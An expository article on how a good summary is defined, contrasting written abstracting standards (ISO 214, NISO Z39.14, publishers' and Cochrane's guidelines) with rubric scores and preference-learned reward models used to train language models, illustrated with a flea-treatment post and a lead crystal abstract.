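# Written professional standards and learned preferences as definitions of a good summary

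## Summarization as a task whose instructions leave the goal open

A summary is a short text that conveys the important content of a longer one. Databases of scientific literature have long employed abstractors to write abstracts of other people's documents. To them, an abstract is a short, accurate representation of a document's contents that makes sense without the document. Journals expect authors to supply one with each article. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now summarize articles, meetings and almost anything else on request.

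The request is often little more than "summarize this", which specifies little except that the result should be shorter. Two accurate summaries can keep quite different parts of the same document, and the instruction gives no reason to choose between them. Standards bodies, databases and journals addressed this by writing down what an abstract must contain, what its writer may leave out and what the writer must never add. Developers of language models have often instead paid people to compare summaries, then trained a second model to predict which summary people will prefer.

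### One post, three readers

One example is a Reddit post in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 paper by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. The post is by a veterinary assistant whose dogs have fleas. The family has tried Frontline, Advantage, diatomaceous earth and dish soap. The soap kills the fleas already on a dog but does not keep new ones off, and the other treatments have failed. Many owners nearby report similar trouble. Only one product, Comfortis, has worked. The dogs have had it for about a year without harm, but the assistant has read of severe reactions in other dogs. The assistant asks what other owners use and whether Comfortis does serious damage.

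A parasitologist who tracks resistance to flea treatments would want the observations and their limits:

> A veterinary assistant in San Diego reports that fleas persist on dogs after Frontline, Advantage and diatomaceous earth, and other local owners report similar results. Comfortis has worked for about a year with no side effects in these dogs. The assistant gives no doses or flea counts.

Someone scanning a page of search results only needs to decide whether to open the thread:

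> Question about long-lasting flea control where common products fail. Asks about the safety of Comfortis.

A dog owner who has never heard of these products needs the situation without the brand names:

> The usual flea treatments do not work on this family's dogs. One drug does, but the owner has read that it makes some dogs very ill, and wants to hear about other options.

All three versions are true to the post. The searcher's version is nearly useless to the parasitologist because it leaves out the observation that Comfortis still works. The parasitologist's version would slow the searcher down and puzzle the dog owner. A tighter length limit makes it harder to serve all three readers. A nine-word summary might be "Flea treatments failing in San Diego; is Comfortis safe?", and whether it leaves out the right details depends on who is reading.

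Some requirements are the same for every reader. A summary stating that Comfortis had failed would mislead all three readers, whatever they wanted it for. What the summary should include varies most from reader to reader, along with its wording and length.

### Purpose, audience and the other context factors

The computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, called the general-purpose summary an *ignis fatuus*, a false light that leads travellers astray. In her account, the right form for a summary depends on its intended use as well as the nature of the source. She called these influences "context factors" and sorted them into input, purpose and output factors.

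Input factors describe the source's structure, length, language and genre, how much knowledge of the subject it presumes, and whether it is one document or several. Purpose factors describe the situation, the audience and the use. A situation is "tied" when the summarizer knows in advance who will use the summary, when and for what, and "floating" otherwise. An audience may be narrow, like the readers of a law abstracts journal, or so mixed that the summarizer can assume little about it. A summary may help people find, preview or remember the source, help them decide to read it, or replace it.

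Output factors describe the summary itself. Its material may cover everything important in the source or, deliberately, only some kinds of information, such as the observations in an astronomy paper. Its format may be running text or text under fixed headings. Its style may be informative, reporting the source's content on a topic, or indicative, giving only the source's subject. The parasitologist's summary above is informative and the searcher's is indicative. Spärck Jones added critical summaries, which assess the source, and aggregative ones, which relate several sources to one another.

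Spärck Jones considered the purpose factors most important and treated the output factors as choices that follow from them. She gave the example of a service that sends public librarians summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. The situation is floating, since the service does not know the circumstances in which each librarian will read the summary. The audience is broad, and the summary has to replace the review, which the librarian may be unable to get. She concluded that the summary should be a running text that covers the whole review, indicates which aspects of the book the reviewer considered and conveys the reviewer's attitude. She thought even a careful analysis of purpose would leave some choices to judgement, because people write summaries for future use, which nobody can foresee completely.

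Spärck Jones argued that a "basic" summary, which shrinks the source in proportion and leaves purpose to the reader, is not neutral, because it relies on a hidden assumption that its readers know about as much as the readers of the original. That assumption is natural for the abstract of a journal article, but it fails for the dog owner, who does not know what "Frontline" is.

Researchers accepted the argument more readily than they acted on it. Spärck Jones (2007), reviewing a further decade of work in a report also called *Automatic summarising*, found that developers often did little to base their systems on these factors, and called for evaluation that takes account of what summaries are for. In *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?*, ter Hoeve, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2020) noted that purpose factors still received little attention, although the standard definitions of the task mention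 them. One definition they quote, from the computational linguist Inderjeet Mani, calls for presenting content "in a manner sensitive to the user's or application's needs".

### Underspecified requests to language models

Research on language models describes the same difficulty as underspecification. A task is underspecified when its instruction allows many different outputs without specifying which is best. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification in a prompt as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. Its example is a travel assistant whose developer specified a friendly tone but forgot to say whether it should remind users about visas.

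This matters more to a developer than to a person with a one-off request. Yang and colleagues point out that the person can try again until an answer satisfies, while the developer needs one prompt to serve many users in situations the developer never sees. An abstracting service is in much the same position as the developer, because it gives many abstractors one set of instructions for documents that nobody has read yet. Some requirements are also conditional. The visa reminder, for example, applies only to travel abroad, and a rule that a summary must report side effects would apply only to documents about treatments. Whoever writes the instructions has to think of such cases beforehand.

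Underspecification also affects judging. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contextualized Evaluations* that rating answers to underspecified queries is an ill-posed task. Their example of a query with many valid answers is a request to summarize recent work on mRNAs. If one rater imagines a student asking and another imagines a molecular biologist, they can disagree without either making a mistake. They propose attaching follow-up questions and answers to the query, so that every rater judges for the same imagined user. Their list of commonly missing context includes the intended audience, the user's expertise and intent, and the length and format of the answer. Most of this list would fit under Spärck Jones's purpose and output factors.

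### Scoring a summary against written criteria

One way to close the gap is to write a specification that states what an acceptable output must contain, may omit and must not do. The international standard ISO 214 and its American counterpart, Z39.14, are specifications for abstracts in general. NISO (1997), the US standards organization for libraries and publishing, gave informative and indicative abstracts separate clauses in Z39.14. House instructions do the same job for one publisher or database, and reporting checklists do it for one kind of study.

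To train or grade a model with a specification, developers turn it into a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry weights. A judge marks each criterion as met (z = 1) or not met (z = 0). The judge may be a person or an LLM judge, meaning a language model that does the marking. With w for the weight of a criterion, the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

score = Σw·z / Σw

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to train language models. Dividing by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1, so scores can be compared across tasks with different numbers of criteria.

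Stiennon and colleagues print two summaries of the flea post, both written by one of their models. According to Summary A, fleas are becoming resistant to products including Comfortis, and the poster wants something lasting that won't harm the dogs. According to Summary B, nothing has worked, Comfortis is not a long-term solution, and the poster wants information about it. A small rubric, invented here for a reader who might reply to the post, would score them as follows.

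| Criterion: the summary conveys that... | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the usual treatments have failed | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Comfortis has worked | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| the author worries about harm to the dogs | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| the author wants information on Comfortis in particular | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |

Summary A wins, but Summary B would win by the same margin if the last two weights were swapped. Somebody has to choose those weights by judging what the reader needs.

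### Scoring a summary by predicted preference

The other way starts from choices. Labelers, people whom a developer pays to compare or rate outputs, see two summaries of the same document and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a network that gives any single summary a score r. For two summaries a and b of the same document, the model's predicted probability that a labeler prefers a is:

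P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give σ(0) = 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Each further point multiplies the odds by e, roughly 2.7.

During training, the penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is about 0.31 when the model scores the chosen summary one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores it one point below. Training therefore moves the scores towards agreement with the labelers. The resulting score is a preference-learned reward, and the developer can then train another model to write summaries that score higher.

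The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries average 0. A reward of 0.56 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward, unlike a rubric score of 0.56, which means that the summary met criteria worth 56% of the weight.

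A one-point difference in score can also arise in more than one way. Every labeler might find the choice close and pick Summary A 73% of the time. Or 73% of labelers might imagine a dog owner as the reader and firmly choose A, while the rest imagine a parasitologist and firmly choose B. The comparisons fit the same score difference in both cases, but in the second the labelers disagree about the summary's purpose, so no single ranking can satisfy them all.

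### What each score preserves

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the marks for each criterion are enough to compute which of two summaries scores higher, but the preference alone isn't enough to recover the marks. For example, neither of the flea summaries conveys that Comfortis works, and a vote for either one doesn't record that shared failure.

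Preferences also have an advantage, because a labeler can respond to a quality that nobody thought to write down, whereas a criterion missing from a rubric has no effect on the score. The rubric above has no criterion for false statements, so Summary A, which contradicts what the post says about Comfortis, loses only the three points it would have lost by leaving Comfortis out. A careful labeler might well object to the falsehood, but the rubric's author would have to add a criterion for it.

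In practice the two approaches overlap. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers written guidance on what makes a good summary, but told them there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading one quality against another. Applying written criteria, in turn, requires a judge who can decide whether a sentence meets them.

### Coverage, omission and auditability

Coverage is the share of a document's important information that the summary conveys. What counts as important depends on the reader's purpose, so a coverage figure means little until somebody has said who the reader is. An omission is something the reader needed that the summary leaves out. A summary can have low coverage without an omission, as the two sentences about fleas do for the searcher. The same is true of Spärck Jones's deliberately partial summaries, which can leave out everything except the observations if the reader wanted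 only those. A long and otherwise thorough summary that dropped the reports of severe reactions would have high coverage, but its omission could lead to somebody's dog being hurt.

Auditability is how far a third party can check why an output was judged good or bad, and against which rule. A bare vote between two summaries gives them very little to check. A written reason gives them more, and a mark beside each published criterion lets them reread the summary and dispute a particular mark. If an LLM judge instead reads the whole rubric and returns one overall number, as in another version Gunjal and colleagues tried, a third party can still read the rubric but cannot see which criteria decided the score. A judgement can be easy to audit and still be wrong, as when a judge consistently applies a bad rule, but people can then find the rule and argue about it.

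### What different kinds of evidence can show

Published standards and house instructions are evidence of what experienced institutions thought they had to spell out. Where two publishers gave different instructions, they may have wanted abstracts for different purposes. Neither kind of document shows whether abstractors followed it. Observations of abstractors at work are therefore useful, because they show how much the rules left to judgement. Comparisons of abstracts from before and after a new rule come closer to measuring its effect, but they mostly check whether required items appear, and other things may have changed in the same years.

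Training experiments can show whether raising a particular score produces summaries that judges rate more highly. The value of this evidence depends on the judges, so experiments on what people miss when they compare summaries matter for every result based on human choices. Checks of deployed AI summaries against professional criteria show how products perform, but are less useful for identifying causes, since a developer may have combined several training methods in one product.

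Spärck Jones was sceptical of the most common tests. Checking a summary against its source requires someone to identify the important points, which is the skill being tested, and checking it against a human summary assumes the human one is the best standard. She preferred to test a summary against its purpose. For the librarians, that would mean checking whether they make the same purchases from the summaries as from the full reviews. She conceded that such a study would need careful sampling, and perhaps a large scale, to separate the effect of the summaries from other influences such as price.

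## What the published abstracting standards require

Two published standards set general rules for abstracts in any field. The International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards institutes, published *Documentation* (1976), usually cited as ISO 214. The American counterpart to ISO 214 is NISO's *Guidelines for Abstracts* (1997), numbered Z39.14. Each standard gives its rules in four or five pages, followed by sample abstracts. The rules apply whether the document's author or a professional abstractor writes the abstract.

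ISO defined an abstract much as abstractors do, but specified that it should be written "without added interpretation or criticism". It used "summary" only for a restatement of the main findings at the end of a document, meant for someone who has just read the rest. By those definitions, a person who pastes an article into a chatbot and asks for a summary usually wants an abstract.

### Drafting, comments and ballots

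The first version came from Z39, an American committee on library and publishing standards that later became NISO. According to NISO, a drafting subcommittee took over the work in January 1969, after two earlier ones had begun it. Its members had written and edited papers, prepared abstracts or taught others to prepare them, in fields from physics to education. They drew on a guide by two physics organizations and UNESCO, and sent their draft to standards groups, the full committee and many other interested people. They received more than 50 substantive comments and revised the draft extensively. B. H. Weil's *Standards for writing abstracts* (1970) describes the project, and the standard appeared in 1971.

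The subcommittee's chairman then led the international working group that wrote ISO 214, largely from the American text. ISO circulated the draft to its members in May 1974. Institutes in 28 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, approved it, and none disapproved. An American committee under Edward Cremmins later took changes and examples from ISO 214 for the 1997 edition of the American standard, and NISO's members voted on the result between April and July 1996.

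The two standards are therefore not independent. Where they agree, one committee may have copied the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had arrived at the same rule separately. Their differences are more informative, because the 1997 committee had the international text when it chose which rules to keep. Both standards also rest on expert judgement. NISO's account of the drafting describes expertise, comments and votes, but no trial in which readers used abstracts written under the rules.

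### Informative and indicative abstracts

ISO wanted every abstract to be as informative as the document allowed. It accepted an indicative abstract only where the document's nature or length ruled out anything fuller, as with a broad review or a whole book. One of its examples is an indicative abstract of a paper on dust in gas pipelines. The abstract lists the influences that the paper considers, such as friction and particle size, and states that experiments verified the correlations. It doesn't include the correlations, so an engineer who needs one has to get the paper.

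Writers can also combine the two, reporting the main findings and only mentioning the other topics. Readers can then tell what was left out, because the abstract names those topics without giving the findings on them.

In a footnote, ISO conceded that indicative abstracts cost less to prepare and that some publishers could afford nothing better, but warned against confusing such economies with standards of quality.

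NISO put less weight on the ranking. It based the choice on the abstract's purpose, and suggested informative abstracts for experiments and surveys and indicative ones for essays, editorials and very long documents. The boundary between the two kinds is not sharp. Both organizations printed nearly the same abstract of an article about conflict between departments in a company, but ISO presented it as a typical combination of the two kinds, while NISO classed it as informative.

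### The elements of a complete abstract

An informative abstract under either standard states the document's purpose, methodology, results and conclusions. The purpose covers the objectives and scope of the study, or the reason for writing the document. ISO allowed the writer to omit the purpose when the title already makes it clear, whereas NISO asked the writer to state it without repeating the title. Both called for only as much methodology as the reader needs to understand the rest. For a new technique, ISO also asked for the basic principle, the range of operation and the accuracy users can obtain.

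The conclusions should explain what the results imply, particularly for the stated purpose. They may include recommendations and accepted or rejected hypotheses.

An abstract can also include "collateral information", meaning findings that are incidental to the document but valuable to people in other fields. ISO's examples include new compounds and newly determined physical constants. ISO told writers to include such findings, while NISO only permitted it. Both warned against exaggerating their importance. The rule helps readers the author didn't have in mind, such as a chemist searching a database for a compound that someone made while studying something else. A summary that shortened every part of the paper in proportion would probably omit the compound.

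The order of the elements can change with the audience. NISO printed two abstracts of a Mississippi field test on sweet potatoes. The first begins with the damage parasitic worms do to the crop, then describes the test plots, and then names the fumigants that worked. The second begins with the finding that fumigating the soil can increase yield and quality, so a grower deciding what to buy would get the answer sooner from it.

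### Fidelity to the document

Both standards forbid "information or claims not contained in the document itself". The flea-post summary that listed Comfortis among the failing products would be unacceptable under this rule, however well it covered everything else.

The rule requires an abstract to be faithful to the document, so if a paper contains a mistake, the abstract repeats it. ISO's definition does not allow an abstractor who notices the mistake to add a warning. NISO recognized an uncommon form, the "critical abstract", in which a specialist comments on the work. In its example, about the behaviour of a reinforced resin under heat, the abstractor criticizes the paper for lacking a thorough error analysis. The ban on added claims has no exception for this criticism.

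An abstract must also make sense without the document. Writers should define unfamiliar terms and abbreviations, but include little or no background. These instructions conflict for outsiders, who often lack that background. One of ISO's sample abstracts compares tungsten carbide with "Raney platinum" for use in fuel cells and doesn't explain what Raney platinum is. In practice, "self-contained" seems to mean that somebody who already knows the field can understand the abstract without the paper. Spärck Jones objected to the same hidden assumption about the reader in the general-purpose summary.

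ISO asked writers to keep the "basic information and tone" of the original, and NISO asked them to keep the original's "balance and emphasis". A summary containing only true statements can still fail these requirements, for instance by spending most of its length on a side result.

NISO exempted "slanted" abstracts, which present one part of a document, or one perspective on it, to a specialized audience. It illustrated them with three abstracts of a 1964 paper by Stoll, Chianta and Munroe on what happens when flames touch various materials:

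- The plastics industry's version reports that fabrics of a heat-resistant fibre broke down at 427 °C and burned through in three to six seconds.
- The rubber industry's version reports that measured temperatures behind thin layers of silicone rubber agreed very well with theory.
- The version for makers of protective clothing and aircraft gives no measurements. It states that the experiments help to explain why two layers of clothing protect against burns much better than one, but not what the explanation is.

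The three abstracts have almost no facts in common, and NISO presented all of them as legitimate. The writer of a slanted abstract knows the audience in advance and can therefore tell which omissions are harmless. An abstract for a general database has to serve readers in all three industries, so it is safer to keep the balance of the original document.

### Deciding which findings to leave out

Most papers contain more findings than an abstract can hold. For that case ISO listed five kinds of finding and told writers to favour some of them:

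- events that are both new and verified
- results whose value will last
- significant discoveries
- results that conflict with earlier theories
- results that, to the author's knowledge, bear on a practical problem

NISO kept new and verified events and contradictions of earlier theories, but dropped long-term value, significance and practical relevance. Losing practical relevance matters more than losing the other two, which were hard to apply. Nobody can check a finding's long-term value on the day of publication, and "significant" does little more than restate the question of which findings to include.

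Suppose the veterinary assistant had published the flea observations as a short paper, with too many findings to fit in the abstract. Under ISO's list, there are strong grounds for including the finding that Comfortis still works, because Comfortis is the only thing that has solved a practical problem for pet owners. There is little reason to include this finding under NISO's list, since it contradicts no theory and one household's experience hardly verifies it. The failure of the usual treatments might qualify under NISO's list because it contradicts what people believed about them. An abstractor working strictly from that list could therefore report that the usual treatments failed and leave out that Comfortis works.

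Neither list ranks its entries, so an abstractor with room for one more finding must choose between, say, a contradicted theory and a newly verified event. Both lists omit harmful side effects. ISO's might cover them as practically relevant findings, but only if the author recognized their relevance. CONSORT for Abstracts, a later reporting checklist for clinical trials, has a separate item for harms. The standards also impose no general duty to tell readers that an abstract has left findings out.

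ISO added rules about the findings an abstract includes. Writers may report results and conclusions together, but they must keep conjecture apart from fact. They should make clear whether a number is raw or derived, and whether it comes from one observation or repeated measurements. They should also indicate the limits of a finding's accuracy and reliability and the range over which it is valid.

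These rules protect the words that are easiest to cut. If a writer deletes "about", "probably" or "in one season", the sentence is still grammatical, shorter and more confident, and the reader can't tell that anything is missing. ISO worded its rule about conjecture more strongly than most of its instructions, using "must" instead of "should" or a plain imperative.

None of these rules appears in the 1997 American text, and NISO gave no reason for leaving them out. The text still gives some protection, because it requires an abstract to be "objective" and to keep the original's emphasis. A critic would have to argue that turning a guess into a fact changes the emphasis, whereas under ISO 214 the critic could point to the clause. Abstracts are therefore harder to audit on this point under the American text, even if its committee cared just as much about accuracy.

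NISO's sample abstracts suggest that it wanted abstracts to report statistical uncertainty. One, about how students with different "brain dominance" learned to use a computer program, reports that only three of the 24 students were right-brain dominant and mentions the statistical limitations of such a small group. Another, about a hospital survey, gives a 95% confidence interval for every odds ratio. But these examples appear in an appendix that NISO expressly excluded from the standard, so writers aren't required to follow them.

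ISO did not always follow its own rule about conjecture. Its abstract on silver phosphate follows the rule, giving the explanation that best fits the data and adding that the fit is "not conclusive". Its abstract on poor farmers presents conjecture as a finding. That study collected data from 189 farm operators in a Pennsylvania county in 1957, and the abstract lists four things that the researchers "found" about those living by subsistence farming. Three of them describe the farmers' values and behaviour. The fourth is that these farmers must respond to an attempt to change what they regard as prestigious if they are to escape poverty. That is a prediction or a recommendation, but the abstract numbers it with the observations. NISO reprinted the abstract with the list unchanged.

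### Length limits

A length limit determines how often the priority rule applies. The two standards set similar limits for ordinary papers but differ on long documents.

| Document | ISO | NISO |
|---|---|---|
| Most papers, and parts of books | fewer than 250 words | 250 words |
| Notes and short communications | fewer than 100 words | 100 words |
| Editorials and letters to the editor | often a single sentence | 30 words |
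| Long documents such as theses | fewer than 500 words, preferably on one page | 300 words, on one page |

The American standard limits a thesis abstract to 300 words, where ISO allowed 500. Writers following the American standard must therefore leave out more, and they have a shorter list of priorities to help them decide what to keep.

Both organizations treated the figures as defaults. ISO noted that a document's contents often matter more than its length in deciding how long the abstract should be. NISO offered its figures for cases where nobody has specified a length. It also wanted the length to suit the document's potential usefulness, because a long abstract full of keywords turns up in more searches than a short one. It asked writers to put "middle class and working class" instead of "middle and working class" so that a search for the phrase "middle class" would succeed.

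### The abstract on lead, phrase by phrase

One of ISO's examples of an informative abstract summarizes a two-page paper in *Science* in about 40 words. Takahashi, Mao and Bassett (1969) reported that lead changes its crystal structure under high pressure. At ordinary pressure, its atoms form a face-centred cubic pattern, with one atom at each corner of a cube and one in the middle of each face. At about 130 kilobars, roughly 130,000 times atmospheric pressure, they shift into a hexagonal pattern and the metal shrinks slightly.

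| Phrase | Clause of ISO 214 that it satisfies |
|---|---|
| "An X-ray diffraction study of lead under pressure" | 4.2: names the method and gives no unnecessary detail |
| "has shown that" | 4.3: presents the result as fact and not conjecture |
| from "face-centred cubic" to "hexagonal close-packed" | 4.3.1: states the main finding |
| "at room temperature" | 4.3.1: indicates the conditions under which the finding holds |
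| "130 ± 10 kbar" | 4.3.1: gives a result with its limits of accuracy |
| "−0.18 ± 0.06 cm³/mol" | 4.3.1: does the same for the change in volume |

The abstract doesn't state a purpose, but clause 4.1 allows this because the title identifies the paper as an X-ray study of a high-pressure form of lead. The first sentence gives the main theme, as clause 5.5 requires.

The margins carry a good deal of information. For the pressure, 10 out of 130 is about 8%. For the change in volume, 0.06 out of 0.18 is 33%, so the shrinkage could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.24 cm³/mol, and the upper figure is twice the lower. Without the margins the abstract might read:

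> Lead changes from a cubic to a hexagonal structure at room temperature and 130 kbar, and shrinks by 0.18 cm³/mol.

This invented version is shorter and easier to read, and a reader would naturally trust both numbers equally. It violates clause 4.3.1 of ISO 214 but no specific rule in the American standard, although NISO printed the original, including the margins, among its examples.

The original abstract has gaps too. Under clause 4.3.1, it should also indicate whether the numbers are raw or derived, and whether they come from one observation or several. It does neither. X-ray diffraction measures the spacing between atoms, so the researchers must have calculated the change in volume, but only a reader who already knows how diffraction works could infer that. Lack of space cannot explain these omissions, because even the limit for short communications would have left about 60 words unused.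 Clause 4.3.2 also calls for the implications of the result. The abstract gives none, though the paper itself may not have drawn any.

The clauses do not cover some other choices. The sign ± might mean a standard deviation, a standard error or the largest error the researchers thought possible, and ISO did not require writers to say which. It also did not settle whether the second sentence should give the change in volume or describe how the researchers measured the pressure. Clause 4.2 calls for as much method as comprehension requires, which depends on the reader. Someone who wanted to use lead to calibrate a press might well prefer the description of the pressure measurement.

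A checker can compare the abstract with the clauses in this way without reading the paper. They can confirm that the abstract gives a margin of error, but to tell whether the margin is correct, or whether the abstract left out a more important finding, they have to read the paper and judge what matters in it.

### Current status and actual use

Both standards remain current. The American one was reaffirmed in 2002, 2010 and, most recently, January 2015, according to NISO's project record, and NISO still lists the 2015 version.

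ISO 214 has come up for review repeatedly. In 2015 the Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIST) voted to revise it. Needleman (2015), in *ISO votes*, told the association's standards group that no members had commented, and that another organization's vote to revise seemed justification enough. ASIST voted for revision again in 2020, and its *Standards Committee Activities 2020* (2020) records the reasons. Reviewers asked for attention to material other than print and for more examples. They also pointed out that the text ignored data repositories, and suggested more standardization of structured abstracts, which present their content under prescribed headings.

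ISO nevertheless confirmed the standard in December 2020. It opened the next review on 15 October 2025, according to ISO's entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, and confirmed ISO 214 for another five years in its list of decisions for April 2026 (ISO, 2026). The text is now fifty years old and still includes the instruction to put a short abstract in a single paragraph. Confirmation is decided by a vote, and a standard can pass whether many people use it or very few.

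Neither standard's text shows whether anyone followed it. NISO stated in its foreword that authors and editors at many publications had followed the principles since 1971, and that major abstracting services had changed their practices as a result, but it gave no figures for either claim. To test these claims, someone would have to collect abstracts and check which clauses they satisfy, preferably with abstracts from before 1971 for comparison. Even if the abstracts matched the standards well, the cause would be uncertain, because many abstractors worked from their publisher's instructions and may never have read either standard.

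## How instructions differed from one publisher to another

The first large survey of publishers' instructions grew out of the need to judge whether abstracts produced by computers were any good. By the end of the 1950s, programs could produce a rough abstract. As Gibson (1992) describes them in *Towards a Discourse Theory of Abstracts and Abstracting*, they scored each sentence by how central its words were to the document, then printed the highest-scoring sentences in their original order.

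Borko and Chatman (1963), in *Criteria for acceptable abstracts*, analysed 130 sets of instructions from scientific publications for human abstractors. They compared the instructions on the function, content and form of an abstract, and used the comparison to derive criteria for an acceptable abstract of scientific literature. They concluded that a different subject does not necessarily need a different kind of abstract, but that informative and indicative abstracts differ significantly.

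A developer who turns a specification into a rubric today is doing much the same job. The method's weakness is that it treats publishers' requirements as a guide to quality, and a rule that many publishers share may still be wrong. Borko and Chatman acknowledged that their criteria still needed validating. Gibson was blunter, calling such surveys ethnographies of the authorities that had little to do with readers' expectations. Gibson also noticed that the authorities defined an abstract in remarkably similar ways, but that their rules for writing one often contradicted each other.

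### Eleven sets from the 1990s

For *A Survey of the Content and Characteristics of Electronic Abstracts* (1997), Wheatley and Armstrong contacted 20 database publishers and obtained 11 sets of guidelines, three of them from the Royal Society of Chemistry. Some publishers had nothing to send because they used only authors' own abstracts, and others had no written manual. The shortest guidelines filled a couple of pages, while the agricultural publisher CAB International had a 41-page manual on abstracts alone.

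The table gives eight of the sets. A dash means that the survey records no rule.

| Database and subject | Length | Evaluative comment | Author's abstract or wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOSIG, social science websites | no limit | avoid judgements | – |
| OMNI, medical websites | – | emphasize evaluation | – |
| INSPEC, physics and engineering | under 200 words if possible | – | use the author's abstract if available |
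| LISA, library science | 60–80 words | do not criticize | use the author's abstract; extracts from the text are useful |
| WeldaSearch, welding | 50–100 words, at most 150 | – | rewrite or replace an inadequate author's abstract |
| PsycINFO, psychology | about 120 words at most | – | journal abstracts are acceptable |
| Analytical Abstracts, chemistry | "as brief as possible" | – | avoid the author's phrases and sentences |
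| CAB, agriculture | 100–250 words if informative, up to 500 if indicative | do not criticize | – |

Abstractors for LISA could use less than a third of the 250 words that the published standards allow for an ordinary paper. Actual abstracts varied even more in length. Wheatley and Armstrong sampled about 30 from each of 26 online databases and found average lengths ranging from 19 words in one database to 258 in another.

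The split over evaluation is harder to explain than the split over length. SOSIG and OMNI were both British services that guided university users to worthwhile websites, so both had already made a judgement by listing a site. But SOSIG told its abstractors to avoid judgements, while OMNI stressed evaluation. Social scientists and medical readers both need to know which sites to trust, though medical readers may have more to lose from an unreliable one.

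The publishers also disagreed about copying. LISA's publisher, Bowker-Saur, encouraged abstractors to take extracts from the original and usually saw no need to change them. The Royal Society of Chemistry told its abstractors to avoid copying phrases and whole sentences, and Wheatley and Armstrong concluded that it regarded the practice as plagiarism. INSPEC's publisher took a middle position, accepting an author's abstract but not wanting abstractors to assemble one from sentences in the introduction or conclusion.

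Wheatley and Armstrong found "very little agreement" among the guidelines and no common standards, although the international standard, ISO 214, was 21 years old by then. They warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few sets of guidelines. Some traces of ISO 214 do appear, however. The National Library of New Zealand told its abstractors to retain the original's basic information, order and tone, which is close to the standard's own wording.

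### Details the author thought unimportant

The Welding Institute, which produced WeldaSearch, required its abstractors to name the type of steel and the welding process even when the author said little about them. None of the other sets of instructions had this rule. An article about cracks in pipeline joints, for example, might mention the grade of steel only once, in a paragraph on materials. A summary that followed the author's emphasis would leave the grade out, and an engineer searching for problems with that steel would not find the article.

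This rule can conflict with the American standard, under which an abstract should keep the balance and emphasis of the original. The Welding Institute could depart from the author's emphasis because it knew who its readers were and what they would look up. Its rule is also easy to audit, because a checker can see whether a steel named in the article also appears in the abstract without having to decide how important the steel is.

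Other publishers had their own lists. PsycINFO's abstractors had to give a study's location and describe its subjects, for example by age. CAB wanted the organisms, the techniques, and the start and finish dates. The Royal Society of Chemistry wanted facts and figures in its business news database.

These lists are compatible with Borko and Chatman's conclusion about subject matter, though they seem to contradict it. An abstract in agriculture and one in psychology can both be informative, with a purpose, methods and results, and still need different details under "methods". A general standard can supply the headings but not the list of details, which depends on what people in the field search for.

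### Writing for people and for search programs

Once readers could search the full text of abstracts by computer, an abstract's wording affected whether a search found it. The Welding Institute told abstractors to avoid repeating words from the title, but not to be afraid of doing so, since repetition helps a computer search. The National Library of New Zealand wanted abstracts to include synonyms for the subject terms its indexers had already assigned, so that each record would contain more of the words a searcher might try.

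By the mid-1980s, the people who wrote abstracting guidelines agreed on some points of vocabulary, such as avoiding negated forms like "not healthy" for "ill", which someone searching for "ill" would miss. They disagreed about whether an abstractor should use one term consistently or vary it. Synonyms give a search more chances to succeed, but a reader may wonder whether two names refer to the same thing. Nobody had established which policy led to better searches, so two publishers with the same readers could have sensible reasons for giving opposite instructions.

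### Cochrane's fixed phrases

Cochrane, an international organization, publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a medical question. Ware, Walton and Burton (2021) set out detailed rules for Cochrane UK in *Guide to writing abstracts for systematic reviews* and give reasons for many of them. They say the abstract is for physicians, other health professionals and clinical researchers, while the general public gets a separate plain-language summary. The abstract must still report what matters most to patients.

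Writers of Cochrane abstracts take much of the text from approved wording. They use the vocabulary of GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, to describe how certain a finding is. In the guide's examples, "probably" goes with moderate certainty and "may" with low certainty. Ware and colleagues explain that the words are fixed so that each means the same thing in every abstract and translators can agree once on how to translate it.

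In one specimen sentence, aspirin "probably" increases recovery scores after a stroke. A bracket gives the evidence:

- The difference is 13 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 20.
- It comes from three studies with 156 participants, and the certainty is moderate.
- The smallest difference that would matter clinically is 10 points.

The best estimate, 13, is above the threshold of 10, but the interval goes down to 5, so the real benefit could be too small to matter. A summary that reported only "aspirin probably increases recovery scores" would be accurate but would leave out that possibility.

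ISO told writers to separate conjecture from fact and left the wording to them. Cochrane's fixed phrases make that separation easier to audit, because a checker can compare "probably" with the evidence rating in brackets. The checker would need the full review to judge whether the evidence deserved a moderate rating.

The guide is equally specific about what to leave out. One original abstract named five databases, trial registers and other sources. The revised version states only that the reviewers used "standard, extensive Cochrane search methods" and gives the date of the latest search. This wording is enough for readers who know Cochrane's methods, but newcomers will learn very little from it. Ware and colleagues also exclude p-values and the number of studies the reviewers screened. They require abstracts to keep any limitation that could affect the results, such as ignoring studies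 in languages other than English.

### When the studies are silent about harm

Cochrane's guide has a separate rule for adverse effects because a trial report can omit them for more than one reason. The rule bases the abstract's statement on whether the researchers planned to look for adverse effects and whether they reported any.

| | Adverse effects reported | None reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers planned to look** | Report them in the standard way. | State that the researchers found none, if they wrote so. Otherwise state that it is uncertain whether there were none. |
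| **Researchers did not plan to look** | Report them, and add that it is uncertain whether anyone looked systematically. | State that it is uncertain whether none occurred or nobody recorded them. |

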